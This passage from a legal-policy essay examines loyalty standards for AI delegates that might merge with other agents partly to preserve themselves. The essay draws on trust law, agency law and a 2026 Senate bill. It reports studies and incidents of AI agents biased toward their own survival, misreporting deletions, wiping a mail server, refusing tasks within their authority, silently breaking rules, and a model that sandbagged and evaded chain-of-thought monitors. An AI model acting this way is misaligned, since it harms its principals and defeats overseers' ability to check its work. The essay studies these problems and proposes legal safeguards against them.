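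The trustees worried mainly that LTV's pension plans were short of money and might drain Grumman's. Public filings would have shown them that about 93 per cent of the shortfall was in plans for LTV's steel workers, which LTV kept separate. LTV had said that it would not touch Grumman's plan, but the trustees never asked it to make that promise binding. Their only legal adviser at the meeting was a junior lawyer employed by Grumman.

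Buying more shares was even harder to defend. If the bid succeeded, the plan would own a minority stake in a company that the trustees expected LTV to run badly. If it failed, the plan could buy the shares for less after the price dropped. Friendly found it almost impossible to believe that the trustees had any purpose except to block the bid.

About 17,000 of the plan's 22,000 members signed petitions supporting the trustees, according to one member's sworn statement. The court still upheld an order barring the trustees from dealing in Grumman shares, but it cancelled the appointment of an outside manager for those shares because the order already gave enough protection until trial. The trustees kept control of more than 90 per cent of the plan's assets and lost control only of the decisions that their conflict affected.

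Friendly also rejected an argument that the trustees had broken one of ERISA's outright bans, because he read that ban as covering only deals between the plan and someone with opposing interests. The trustees made no such deal by keeping the shares, but they still had to meet the general duties of loyalty and prudence. His reasoning helps with the version of Ana's case in which a delegate that would lose its goals in a merger wrongly advises her to stay out. She would have no transaction to undo, but a court could examine how the delegate reached its advice and stop it from deciding the question again. The comparison is inexact because Friendly considered the purchase worse than the refusal to sell and did not decide whether the refusal alone would have justified the order.

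In a later appeal in the same case, the court measured the loss by comparing what the plan had earned with what it would have earned from a prudent alternative, according to Lexplug's *Donovan v. Bierwirth*. If Ana's delegate wrongly kept her out of the merger with 1,000 others, her loss on this measure would be 8, the difference between 100 and 108. If it had recommended that merger and ignored the smaller one, her loss would be 4, even though she was better off than before.

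### Which safeguards would work for Ana

The law let fund advisers profit from a handover in a setting where independent directors could examine the deal and dissatisfied investors could cash in their shares. Company directors, whose conflicts the law also came to tolerate, worked under similar checks. Trust beneficiaries usually cannot leave, but legislatures still let banks pool their money. Banks had been running pooled funds for decades by the time most states exempted mutual funds. No legislature has had comparable experience with merging AI delegates.

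Under rule 17a-8, the directors of each fund consider that fund's interests. Ana has no board, so she would need someone else to consider hers separately. A panel for all 1,001 principals could check that the joint agent was safe and its terms were fair, but it would not know that Ana had a better offer from a group of 50. If each person's review took seven hours, as a fund's does, the total would be 7,007 hours, more than three years of full-time work for one person. AI reviewers could work faster, but models that protect other AI systems from shutdown may not be disinterested. Lazard chose its fund's directors, but the delegate's maker should not choose the reviewers.

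Leaving would also be harder for Ana than for Lazard's investors. A mutual fund can pay departing investors the price of their shares, but Ana's place in the joint agent has no price, and she would want to get back her contracts, her records and a delegate that knows her. The joint agent could keep her records separate, and the maker could store a working copy of her old delegate. Because software is easier to preserve than a bank's old trust department, Ana could be better protected in this respect than a trust beneficiary.

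A stored copy would also reduce the conflict, since a delegate that is sure of being preserved has less to gain from merging. But the copy would become less useful as the joint agent signed group contracts that were hard to divide. Ana would need the right to leave early, which the other principals might refuse to give her.

The conditions in section 15(f) are easier to adapt. A rule could require most of the people supervising the joint agent to be independent of both its operator and the makers of the old delegates for the first three years, and could limit the operator to its ordinary fee for the first two years. The $2 a month in the earlier example would be allowed if it paid for a real service, but secret commissions for steering Ana's contracts to particular suppliers would not.

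The rule in *Rosenfeld* would work if the merger's organisers offered the delegate extra computing power for bringing Ana in, which is close to what the investors accused Dun & Bradstreet of doing. The maker could refuse the offer or give the power back while Ana stayed in the merger. The survival of the delegate's memory is harder to classify. Lazard promised to pass its research to Moody's, and the joint agent would likewise need what the delegate knew about Ana in order to serve her. It would not need any tendency the delegate had to protect itself, but if the system was trained as a whole, nobody may be able to remove that tendency and keep the knowledge.

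## Loyalty standards in agency law and in proposals for AI agents

Most of the investors and pension members in those cases could not give orders to the people who managed their money. Ana can give orders to her delegate, so agency law is a closer match for her case than trust law. American agency law once had a loyalty standard as strict as the trustee's, but has relaxed it further than trust law has.

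### How agency law relaxed its standard

The American Law Institute's second Restatement of Agency, from 1958, required an agent to act solely for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the agency. Section 8.01 of the third, from 2006, leaves out "solely" and requires the agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit, which the agent can do while also gaining something. The older wording still appears in summaries, such as that of Cheong and colleagues, who compare AI agents with the legal kind and describe the duty under section 8.01 as acting "solely for the Principal".

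The change is smaller than it looks, because section 8.02 strictly bars an agent from taking a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business unless the principal agrees. If an agent sells your house for more than you had hoped and quietly accepts $1,000 from the buyer, he must give you the $1,000, even if you cannot show that the buyer would have paid you more.

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a 2006 model statute that many states have adopted, goes further. A power of attorney is a document in which one person authorises another to handle her affairs, often in case she becomes too ill to do so herself. Under section 114(d), an agent who acts with care, competence and diligence for the principal's best interest is not liable "solely because the agent also benefits from the act" or has a conflicting interest. The word "solely", which restricted the agent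 in the older rule, here restricts the principal, who cannot win by proving only that the agent gained.

The official comment to the section gives a practical reason. Most people who hold these powers are relatives, and they often own property jointly with the principal or expect to inherit from her. A daughter who uses her mother's savings to replace the leaking roof on her mother's house may one day own the house, so a strict reading of the sole-interest rule would put her in breach.

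Section 114(d) resembles Langbein's best-interest rule, but Langbein would make the fiduciary prove that the act was best for the person served, and section 114(d) leaves open who has to prove it. Under section 201, an agent cannot delegate its authority unless the document expressly allows it, so the daughter could not hand her mother's affairs to a neighbour without that permission.

### A principal who can say no

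An agent with a conflict of interest can usually ask the principal for consent, which the principal can refuse. The principal can also end the agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to, but may owe damages for breaking the promise.

This could support a looser rule, since a principal who can dismiss her agent has less need of a court. It could equally support a stricter one, because an agent who could have asked for permission has little excuse for acting without it. The trustee in *Keech* could not have asked the child for permission to take the lease, but Ana's delegate can ask her in seconds.

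Dismissing an agent does little to undo what the agent has already done. If an agent signs a contract within his authority on Monday and his principal dismisses him on Tuesday, the contract still binds her. Ana can switch off her delegate after the merger, but that will not remove her contracts from the joint agent. She also has to know that something has happened before she can respond, and she might not if the delegates stayed separate and only adopted a shared goal.

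Agency law recognizes powers that the person who granted them cannot withdraw, and the other principals could use one as a model if they insist that Ana give up the right to leave. For example, a borrower might give a lender the power to sell her car if she stops paying, and the lender needs to know that she cannot cancel it before then. The third Restatement does not treat the lender as the borrower's agent when it uses this power, because the lender holds it for its own benefit. If a joint agent held Ana's authority for the benefit of the whole group, and she could not withdraw it, a court might decide that it was no longer her agent either. Ana would then lose the agent's duty of loyalty to her as well as the right to leave.

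Powers of attorney fit poorly with the view that the right to revoke justifies a lenient standard. Under the uniform act, the power continues after the principal loses mental capacity unless the document provides otherwise, so section 114(d) applies to many people who can no longer supervise or dismiss their agents. The drafters accepted this for the sake of honest relatives, but AI companies do not deserve the same sympathy.

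### Who would owe the duty

If a human agent had taken Ana into the merger, she could sue him. But her delegate is software, and *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, points out that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. On that view, Ana made the merger herself and nobody betrayed her. A duty placed on the software would also be useless, because software has no assets to pay a judgment.

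They would put the duty on companies, both the developer that trained the model and the deployer that offers it to users as an agent. They doubt that judges will do this on their own, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent, and users do not direct the companies behind their software. So they see agency law as a template, and think that Congress or regulators would have to create the duty.

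If the duty falls on companies, it can be hard to tell which company broke it. Suppose one company's training left a model biased towards its own survival, and another company built Ana's delegate from that model. The company that trained the model may never have heard of the merger, and the one that built the delegate may not have known about the bias. Cheong and colleagues add that, without internal records, an outsider cannot tell whether a harmful result came from careless testing, a known risk or a deliberate trade-off. They suggest several legal tools for such cases, including strict liability for certain harms and a shift in the burden of proof where the defendant controls the evidence. The shift in the burden of proof is close to what Langbein wants for trustees.

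Some scholars would instead borrow the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. Courts applying it ask whether the employee was doing the job or pursuing a purpose of his own. Cheong and colleagues think this test does not suit AI agents, because they have no personal motives. If a court did accept that a delegate had merged in order to survive, Ana could be worse off, because the company could argue that the delegate was acting for itself and that the company was therefore not responsible.

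A company could also owe loyalty to people on several sides of the same merger. If 600 of the 1,001 delegates came from one company, it would have 600 users who each wanted a larger weight in the joint agent. As Cheong and colleagues summarise the third Restatement, an agent who serves several principals needs the informed consent of all of them. A single user who had not consented would therefore have a complaint, regardless of what the other 599 thought.

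### Can an AI agent be loyal at all?

Cheong and colleagues conclude that AI agents are not ready to be agents in the legal sense. Their argument concerns divided loyalty as well as the duties of disclosure, care and obedience, and a merger would test each of those three duties.

An agent must tell the principal what she would want to know, which assumes that the agent knows what it has done. In one reported case, an AI agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from a permanent memory file, but they were still in the session's working memory. Research from 2023 found that models' written reasoning could leave out what had influenced the answer, such as the position of the correct option in earlier examples. Ana's delegate might therefore sincerely give a wrong explanation for its recommendation. Under a best-interest rule, the company would probably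 offer that explanation as evidence.

An agent must also show the care that a competent agent would. In one case, an AI agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. A study of 14 leading agents found that over 18 months their reliability had improved less than their accuracy, so an agent that succeeded at a task once could fail at it the next time. Cheong and colleagues add that no profession exists to define what a careful AI agent would do. This last point is less troubling than the others, because every occupation lacks settled standards when it is new, and a court could compare Ana's delegate with others that received the same invitation.

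To be obedient, an agent must know whose instructions it is following. The paper cites a case in which someone obtained administrator access from an AI agent by copying its owner's display name in a new channel. The organisers of a merger could impersonate Ana to her delegate in the same way and agree to the merger in her name.

AI agents can also be too cautious. *Loyal Agent Evals*, from the Loyal Agents project, tested agents against fiduciary duties in 47 scenarios and found that a model sometimes refused a task within its authority because of unjustified concerns about permission. The project warns that its pass rates describe only those scenarios. Still, delegates trained to avoid every possible breach might turn down mergers their principals would have welcomed.

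These failures are good evidence that a delegate should not merge on its own authority, but weaker evidence against a legal duty of loyalty. Human agents also forget, misreport and are deceived by impostors, and the law responds by holding someone responsible. Cheong and colleagues themselves want to shift responsibility to the companies.

### Two proposals based on best interests

Genasci Smith and colleagues would require companies to act in the user's best interests within the task she delegated, "free from undisclosed conflicts of interest". Unlike the sole-interest rule, this would let a company keep a conflict as long as it told the user. They do not think disclosure is enough by itself. A user who learns that her travel agent earns commission still cannot see the cheaper hotels it passed over. The company would have to serve her best interests even after telling her about the conflict.

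The detailed obligations in the brief are of different types. A company may not steer users to its own products or partners in ways that "materially undermine the user's interests", which seems to permit steering that harms the user only slightly. Under the much stricter rule on personal data, a company could use what it learned through the agent only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use. This follows the rule for lawyers, who breach their duty of loyalty if they trade shares on a client's secrets, whether or not the client is harmed.

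The data rule would affect almost any merger. Ana's delegate has data on her contracts, savings and habits, and it would be tempting to train a joint agent on the records of all 1,001 principals. If the company allowed this without asking her, it would breach the rule even if her position rose to 108.

The proposal also has a limit that a company could exploit. The duty would apply only while an agent was using authority the user had delegated, and only within the scope of that authority. This limit comes from ERISA, the pensions law in the Grumman case, which makes someone a fiduciary only to the extent that they perform certain functions. If Ana's company blocked the invitation from the group of 50 before it reached her delegate, the company could say that it had been filtering messages and that no agent had been acting for her at the time.

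*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes a similar standard for conversational AI, arguing that a system designed to seem like an attentive adviser should have an adviser's responsibilities. Erickson answers the objection that a hammer owes its user nothing by noting that a hammer does not offer guidance on every part of a person's life, and that the duty could in any case fall on the companies that design and deploy the system.

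Erickson wants the adviser to act in the user's best interest, and to disclose any conflict, eliminate it or refuse to help. Erickson's test for disclosure is whether a reasonable person would think the system compromised by its ownership, financial interests or political incentives. If a user asked Grok about Elon Musk, for example, it could remind her who owns it. Those three categories would cover the $2 a month a company receives from each principal in the merger, but not a system's tendency to favour its own survival, which a reasonable person would surely want to hear about too.

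Refusing to advise is a poor remedy for Ana. It would protect her from a biased recommendation but leave her to assess a contract among 1,001 parties without help. If she gave up and stayed out, she would lose the 8 per cent.

### The AI AGENT Act

In early June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, called for AI agents to owe a duty of loyalty "like that of other fiduciaries" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The draft law that followed later that month, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), is narrower. It covers software that a user expressly authorises to act for her on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers. Such an agent may not manage her affairs in any way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user".

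This is a no-detriment rule, under which a fiduciary may gain from an act as long as the person served does not lose by it. Proving a violation requires showing both the gain and the loss. The rule demands less than a best-interest rule, because an act can leave the user no worse off without being the best one available.

The draft adds duties that apply whether or not the agent gains. The agent must not cause reasonably foreseeable harm or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, and it must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It must also keep real-time records and give them to the user on request. Neither a contract nor any form of user consent can waive these duties. The draft is stricter on this point than trust law, which lets a settlor or an informed beneficiary authorise a conflict.

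One clause bears directly on mergers. An agent may not transfer its authority to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity" without the user's express, specific and revocable authorisation, and the recipient must owe the user the same duties. Because the authorisation must be revocable, Ana would have a right to leave the joint agent. But if "operated by another entity" applies to everything before it, the clause might not cover a joint agent run by the delegate's own maker. It also might not cover a merger in which the delegates transfer nothing and only adopt a shared goal.

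The central ban also has a gap, because it refers to a benefit to the agent, which the draft defines as software. Read literally, the ban would not cover the $2,002 a month that the maker gains from the merger. The duties about harm and expectations would still apply, but the company's gain would no longer be part of the case against it.

The draft puts the duties on the software and requires its provider to take reasonable measures to ensure compliance. A pattern of violations counts against the provider, so a single disloyal act by an agent whose provider had taken those measures might not count against anyone. The definition of "provider" also includes a user who runs an agent for herself, so if Ana ran an open-source delegate on her own computer, she would be responsible for its loyalty to her.

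The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, would enforce the law. It could remove disloyal providers from a register, and for fines it would count each affected user as a separate violation, so one bad merger affecting 1,001 users could count as 1,001 violations. If an approved independent body certified a provider, the FTC would presume that the provider had complied until someone showed otherwise. Langbein's rule instead presumes that a conflicted fiduciary was at fault.

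The official record of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), shows that Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July and that the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing in August, still called it a discussion draft. According to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), a press release from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, the bill would make agents "act in the best interests of users", which sounds stricter than the June wording. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, lists the duties in the introduced bill as avoiding self-dealing and foreseeable harm and following the user's instructions and expectations, among others. These duties are much closer to the June draft, so the phrase in the press release may just be loose wording.

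The firm notes that the bill does not settle when an AI agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. Ana would need both answers to know whether she was in the merger.

The bill is unlikely to become law soon. In September, Warner told Reuters in *'I'm not a doomer'* that he expected Congress to manage only "a set of safety protocols" in the short term. Newer bills deal with other dangers. The Stop Rogue AI Act would set national standards for finding, monitoring and shutting down agents on computer networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. In October, MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* described a bill that would hold developers and operators liable for their agents' cyberattacks. A delegate could comply with both bills and still take Ana into a merger for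 its own benefit.

### Ana's merger under each standard

Suppose Ana expressly approved the merger with 1,000 others, but nobody told her what her delegate would gain or that the group of 50 had offered her 112. The table treats the delegate as if the law could hold it, or the company behind it, to each standard.

| Standard | Closest rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second Restatement of Agency | Sole-interest | Breach, because the delegate gained |
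| Third Restatement, sections 8.01 and 8.02 | Sole-interest for benefits from third parties, looser otherwise | Breach if the merger's organisers supplied the computing power |
| Uniform Power of Attorney Act, section 114(d) | Best-interest | Probably no protection, because the smaller merger was better for her |
| Genasci Smith and colleagues | Best-interest, with disclosure | Breach, because nobody disclosed the conflict |
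| Erickson | Best-interest, with disclosure | Breach, for the same reason |
| Office of Sen. Mark Warner, June draft | No-detriment | No breach of the central ban if the comparison is with staying out |

Under the no-detriment rule, the outcome depends on whether one compares Ana's 108 with the 100 she had before or the 112 she could have had, and the draft does not specify which. A lawyer for the company would compare it with the 100 she would have by staying out, and might well win on the ordinary meaning of "detriment". Ana would then have to argue under the duty of care that a prudent agent would have mentioned the better offer.

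If the smaller merger had never existed, section 114(d) would protect the delegate, provided that it had been careful and the 8 per cent was real. The delegate would still be in breach under the second Restatement and the two disclosure proposals.

Suppose that the 8 per cent was wrong, and the merger left Ana at 97. Under the sole-interest rule, nobody needs to discover this. Under Langbein's version of the best-interest rule, the company would bear the burden of proof, and a biased estimate would make that burden hard to meet. Under the June draft, the FTC would have to establish a loss of 3 per cent, working largely from the delegate's own records. If the provider held a certificate, the case would begin with a presumption in the provider's favour.

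## Which rule suits a delegate that would gain from merging

Langbein thinks the decision to ban or allow a conflict of interest should depend on how the danger it creates compares with the benefit it might bring. This test is sensible, but it can give different answers for trustees and for merging delegates. A delegate may keep fuller records than any bank, but its reasons may be harder to discern, and a merger may be much harder to undo than the sale of a house.

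### What an inquiry is worth

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates what the choice depends on. Suppose a reviewer examines each proposed merger before it happens and blocks the ones that look harmful. Let q be the share of proposals that would harm the principal, G her gain from a good merger and L her loss from a bad one. Let d be the chance that the reviewer catches a bad merger, and c the cost of the review. On average, each proposal is then worth

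(1 − q)G − q(1 − d)L − c

to the principal. Good mergers bring in (1 − q)G, and the bad ones that get past the reviewer cost her q(1 − d)L. If the law prohibits these mergers and everyone obeys, each proposal is worth 0.

Take q = 0.2, G = 10, L = 100 and c = 1. The gain is close to Ana's 8, and a loss of 100 would take everything she has. On average, good mergers bring in 8 per proposal, and bad ones would lose 20 if the reviewer caught none of them. After paying for the review, she gains on average only if d is above 0.65.

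| What the law does with proposed mergers | Average value to the principal |
|---|---|
| Prohibits them | 0 |
| Allows them without any review | −12 |
| Reviews them beforehand and catches 90 per cent of the bad ones | +5 |
| Reviews them beforehand and catches 50 per cent of the bad ones | −3 |
| Reviews them afterwards, catches 90 per cent, and can undo only half of those | −4 |

In the last row, the review stops only 45 per cent of the bad mergers. At the same detection rate, the principal would break even only if a court could undo about 72 per cent of the mergers it caught.

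The answer depends heavily on L. If Ana lost 20 instead of 100 from a bad merger, allowing mergers would be better than prohibiting them even if the reviewer never caught a bad one. So a defender of prohibition has to believe that Ana would lose far more from a bad merger than she would gain from a good one. That is seldom true when a trustee buys the trust's house a little too cheaply. It is more plausible for a merger, because Ana may lose the power to dismiss whoever runs her affairs and then be unable to stop further losses.

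The calculation treats the law as a way to reduce the losses that come from relying on someone else. *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law* (Sitkoff, 2004) argues that trust law should do this, as far as the settlor's instructions allow. A trustee can cause such losses by neglecting what the settlor wanted or what the beneficiaries want. Ana is both settlor and beneficiary, so if she had told her delegate never to merge, no calculation would be needed.

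### What the records would show

Langbein's argument that courts can now find the facts looks even stronger for software, because an operator can log every message, offer and payment. The log could show whether the invitation from the group of 50 reached Ana's delegate, when the delegate opened it, and which figures went into the 8 per cent. But it would not show whether the delegate would have given the same advice if it had nothing to gain from the merger.

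The obvious place to look for that is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Some evidence suggests this would help. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required large purchases to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate, and those suppliers charged nearly twice as much. The models broke the rule more than 6,000 times, and in 96 per cent of those cases their stated reasoning mentioned the rule.

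In the remaining cases the model broke the rule without mentioning it. The share of silent violations ranged from 1.6 to 7.4 per cent, and the two models with the highest shares were among the four that complied most often. A delegate that usually complies could therefore be one of the harder ones to investigate when it does break the rule.

Those models also openly weighed the rule against the user's money, and they had little reason to hide it. A delegate biased towards its own survival could argue entirely from Ana's interests, and a judge could read its whole argument without finding the bias.

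Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that people treat several distinct properties of written reasoning as one. Reasoning can be visible without reflecting the computation that produced the answer. Even when it does reflect that computation, a checker may miss a problem in it.

In a test of the checking, three models analysed computer code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models graded the analyses. The jury saw the code, each model's reasoning and answer, and the correct answer. It graded one model's work correctly 42 per cent of the time, less than the 53 per cent it would have scored by marking everything "correct". Across all three models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, all three jurors accepted an explanation of a flaw even though human reviewers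 found the explanation technically wrong. Two people who graded the same work agreed with each other much more than the jury agreed with either of them.

Analysing code differs from judging a merger, and the jury graded many analyses "partially correct", a grade that might have prompted a second look. But if a merger reviewer caught only 4 in 34 bad mergers, each proposal in the illustration would be worth about −11. The jury's failure also matters for plans to have AI systems review 1,001 people's mergers cheaply.

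Newer models may make the problem worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks.

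These results come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors. OpenAI also judges Astra better aligned overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The drop is encouraging but harder to interpret when the model also reveals less. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

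Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can make a model's written reasoning less legible. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it set, since other companies might take the design further. A court that relied on written reasoning could lose that evidence if makers changed their models' design for reasons unrelated to mergers.

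It also matters which version of the reasoning the court sees. Li and colleagues distinguish the raw text from the provider's summary of it and the explanation a user sees. A summary can leave out the model's hesitations and make its reasoning look more coherent than it was. Ana would probably have only the explanation, so an inquiry would require a right of access to the raw text.

Running the delegate on the same offer with and without its own gain would give better evidence. Li and colleagues' second study, which tested models whose answers could change when the prompt included a hint from an authority, gives this approach some support. A monitor correctly identified the changed answers, but a rule based only on the final answers did equally well, so the reasoning wasn't needed.

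A reviewer has two reasons to run the test on fresh copies of the delegate with the real offer, rather than ask the delegate whether its own prospects influenced it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a criminological study of cheating by AI models, found that a model's answer to a hypothetical question did not predict its behaviour, and that a model asked the same question twice takes the repetition as a request for a different answer. To make those copies, the maker would have to keep the exact version that gave the advice, which it might otherwise delete after a merger.

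Nobody has measured how often such tests would catch a bad merger, so there is no basis yet for assuming that d is above 0.65.

### Deterring a delegate and deterring its maker

A strict rule is also supposed to discourage disloyal mergers before anyone proposes them. It could do that by influencing the delegate or the company that makes it.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law will have to give AI agents incentives of their own, because people will not watch them closely enough. A competent agent, conscious or not, will avoid an act if the penalty sets its goals back more than the act advances them. If Ana's delegate acts as though it wants to survive, a threat to its survival might influence it.

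The penalty has to fall on the right AI, which is hard to ensure because AI agents can copy themselves, split, merge and disappear. This is especially hard after a merger. The delegate that gave Ana bad advice may have stopped running, and the joint agent contains contributions from 1,000 other delegates. If a court cut the joint agent's computing budget, it would hurt all 1,001 principals, including Ana.

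Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. If Ana's delegate worked through one, she could at least sue an entity with money. But the proposal works by giving the AI managers resources they have a reason to protect, so the delegate would have a permanent stake in any merger that affected those resources.

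Threatening a delegate with a penalty can also backfire. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Flash followed the regulation every time when the prompt stated it only as a requirement. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, the model complied only 34 per cent of the time. The fine equalled the saving from using the cheapest supplier, so with an audit unlikely, breaking the rule saved money on average. The effect depends on the model, since five of the twelve models complied every time in both conditions.

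This favours giving a delegate the loyalty rule as a flat requirement, without an estimate of how likely a court is to set the merger aside, but it doesn't show that this is enough. Okamoto and colleagues also found that managers, colleagues and news of what other firms were doing could each make models abandon the regulation. The organisers of a merger would probably try something similar.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* found that a cue against cheating reduced one model's cheating from 95 to 43 per cent and had no effect on two others. Those two had been the most likely to mention deterrence when they refused to cheat in hypothetical cases. The study suggests that safeguards for AI agents may need to be part of their environment, since stating them in the instructions may not work. For mergers, that could mean a system that rejects a delegate's agreement unless an approved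 reviewer has also signed it. *Law-Following AI* would instead put the limit in the agent, arguing that in high-stakes settings designers should build AI agents that obey the law and are loyal to their principals only within its bounds.

The maker is easier to deter than the delegate because it has money and can change the delegate's next version. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* argues that criminal law cannot reach an AI's conduct because an AI is not a legal person, but that convicting a company affects its shareholders and officers. Civil penalties would work similarly.

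Under the strict rule, a maker cannot defend a conflicted merger on its merits, so its safest course is to remove the delegate's gain or get approval. Under Langbein's rule, the maker can also prepare a defence. Some of that preparation would be useful, such as keeping better records. But a maker might also train its delegates to write reasoning that impresses judges, which would make that reasoning worse evidence.

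A lenient rule could also increase the share of bad proposals, because organisers would be more likely to get away with them. In the illustration, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of bad mergers can tolerate this until 45 per cent of proposals are bad. For a reviewer who catches 70 per cent, the average value falls from +1 when 20 per cent of proposals are bad to −1 when 25 per cent are.

### Taking a merger apart

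If Ana wins her case after the merger, someone has to separate her affairs from everyone else's. How hard that is depends on the form the merger took.

| Form of merger | What undoing it would involve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates stay separate but adopt a shared goal | Restoring the earlier version of Ana's delegate | Somebody has to notice the merger |
| Delegates pool their memory and resources | Deleting Ana's records and everything made from them | Other companies may hold copies |
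| A new agent replaces the delegates | Removing Ana's part, or training the agent again without it | It may have no separate part to remove |

Researchers have found ways to merge models so that they can be separated later. *MDM-OC* (Khan, Asif and colleagues, 2025) starts with several models adapted from the same base model and treats each one as the base plus a set of changes. It adjusts the sets so that they don't overlap, then adds them all to the base. To remove one model, it subtracts that model's changes.

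In tests, removing a model this way lowered accuracy by 1.8 per cent on image tasks and 2.3 per cent on language tasks. The losses were 12.3 and 14.7 per cent under task arithmetic, an earlier method that adds the changes without separating them. *Towards Reversible Model Merging For Low-rank Weights* (2025) describes another approach, which stores a small set of components instead of a single merged model and rebuilds the original models from them when needed.

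Both methods require the people doing the merger to plan for its reversal. Khan and colleagues' method also needs every model to share a base, so it would not work for delegates from rival companies that use different bases. They tested it on at most 50 merged models, all small by current standards, and the work of keeping the changes separate grows with the square of the number of models. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, and Ana's merger of 1,001 delegates would make 500,500. Khan and colleagues add that strict separation may limit what related models can learn from each other. Such learning is one of the main reasons to merge delegates.

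If the joint agent was trained on everyone's records together, there may be no separate part to remove. Its operator would need machine unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as though it had never seen certain data. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that many methods only hide the information. One method reduced a model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to forget from 78.9 per cent to between 66 and 71 per cent, depending on the settings. Brief further training brought accuracy back to about 77 per cent.

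They did find one case of targeted forgetting that seemed permanent and did little other damage, so clean removal may be possible, but they call this result exceptionally difficult to achieve. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, says that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness, and that guaranteeing forgetting is still an open problem. A joint agent would keep receiving updates, so a court could not assume that what its operator had suppressed would stay suppressed.

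Information stored outside the model is easier to delete, but only if someone can find all of it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers planted made-up facts in an agent's memory and tried to recover them after deletion. Deleting only the original records left leakage scores of 0.20 and 0.22 on two models, because summaries of the records remained. Rewriting the summaries halved the scores, and deleting everything derived from the records reduced them to zero.

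That test involved a single agent's memory. When many agents share information, a message or a disconnected copy can restore what someone has deleted elsewhere. If another company confirms that it received a deletion request, that doesn't prove it carried the request out. The survey found no study that tested removal across independent agents and their shared memory, which a merger of delegates from several companies would require. Deletion also cannot undo disclosure. If the joint agent told a supplier how much Ana had saved, the supplier would still know after she left.

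Taking away the delegate's gain would also be difficult. Even if a court cut the extra computing budget and made the maker pay for what the delegate had already used, the delegate would keep any skills it had acquired with that computing. Evidence on unlearning suggests that attempts to remove only those skills would be unreliable.

Survival is harder still, because it is only a probability until the day when the maker would have replaced Ana's delegate. If she wins before that day, restoring the old delegate would also restore its 40 per cent chance of survival. If she wins later, the delegate has already survived. The court could delete it, but she might want it back because it knows her contracts. A stored copy from before the merger would avoid some of this conflict, but it would know nothing about the period since.

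### Approval beforehand

These difficulties weaken both the strict rule and Langbein's, since under either one the judge has to find a way to undo the merger. Suppose the strict rule deters nobody, and principals notice every bad merger and can sue for free. If courts can undo only half of the bad mergers, each proposal in the illustration is worth −2, which is better than the −4 from an inquiry held afterwards but worse than never merging.

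For mergers, the timing of the inquiry matters more than which rule applies. When a delegate seeks approval beforehand, the two rules are nearly the same, because a court that considers a trustee's request in advance already applies a best-interest test. The strict rule with advance approval is therefore worth the same as a best-interest inquiry held at that point, which is +5 per proposal if the reviewer catches 90 per cent of bad mergers and −3 if the reviewer catches half.

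The two rules still differ when a delegate merges without asking for approval, because only Langbein's best-interest rule then leaves it a defence. Langbein expects cautious trustees to seek approval anyway, but a delegate has less to fear from a judge who later disagrees, because the judge may be unable to undo the merger. The delegate might sensibly decide to merge first and argue afterwards, which is a good reason to prefer the sole-interest rule for mergers that are hard to undo.

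The law could go further and give an unapproved merger no legal effect. Arbel and colleagues propose that each A-corp hold a secure digital certificate, and that any act without it be legally void. A certificate for approved mergers could work the same way. Ana would then lose the choice, which she would have if the merger were only voidable, to keep an unapproved merger that turned out well.

Approval is also worthwhile only if the review is not too burdensome. In the illustration, a review that catches 90 per cent of bad mergers is worth 6 before subtracting its burden, so it is not worthwhile if the burden exceeds 6. Principals could reduce the burden by sharing the review of the joint agent's safety and general terms, since each would then only need to compare her own alternatives.

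The strict rule would require approval only for mergers that involve a conflict. The group of 50 offered 112 to Ana and nothing to her delegate, so if the maker gained nothing either, that merger could go ahead once Ana agreed. Organisers who wanted to avoid the delay of approval would have a reason to make similar offers.

### A higher standard of proof

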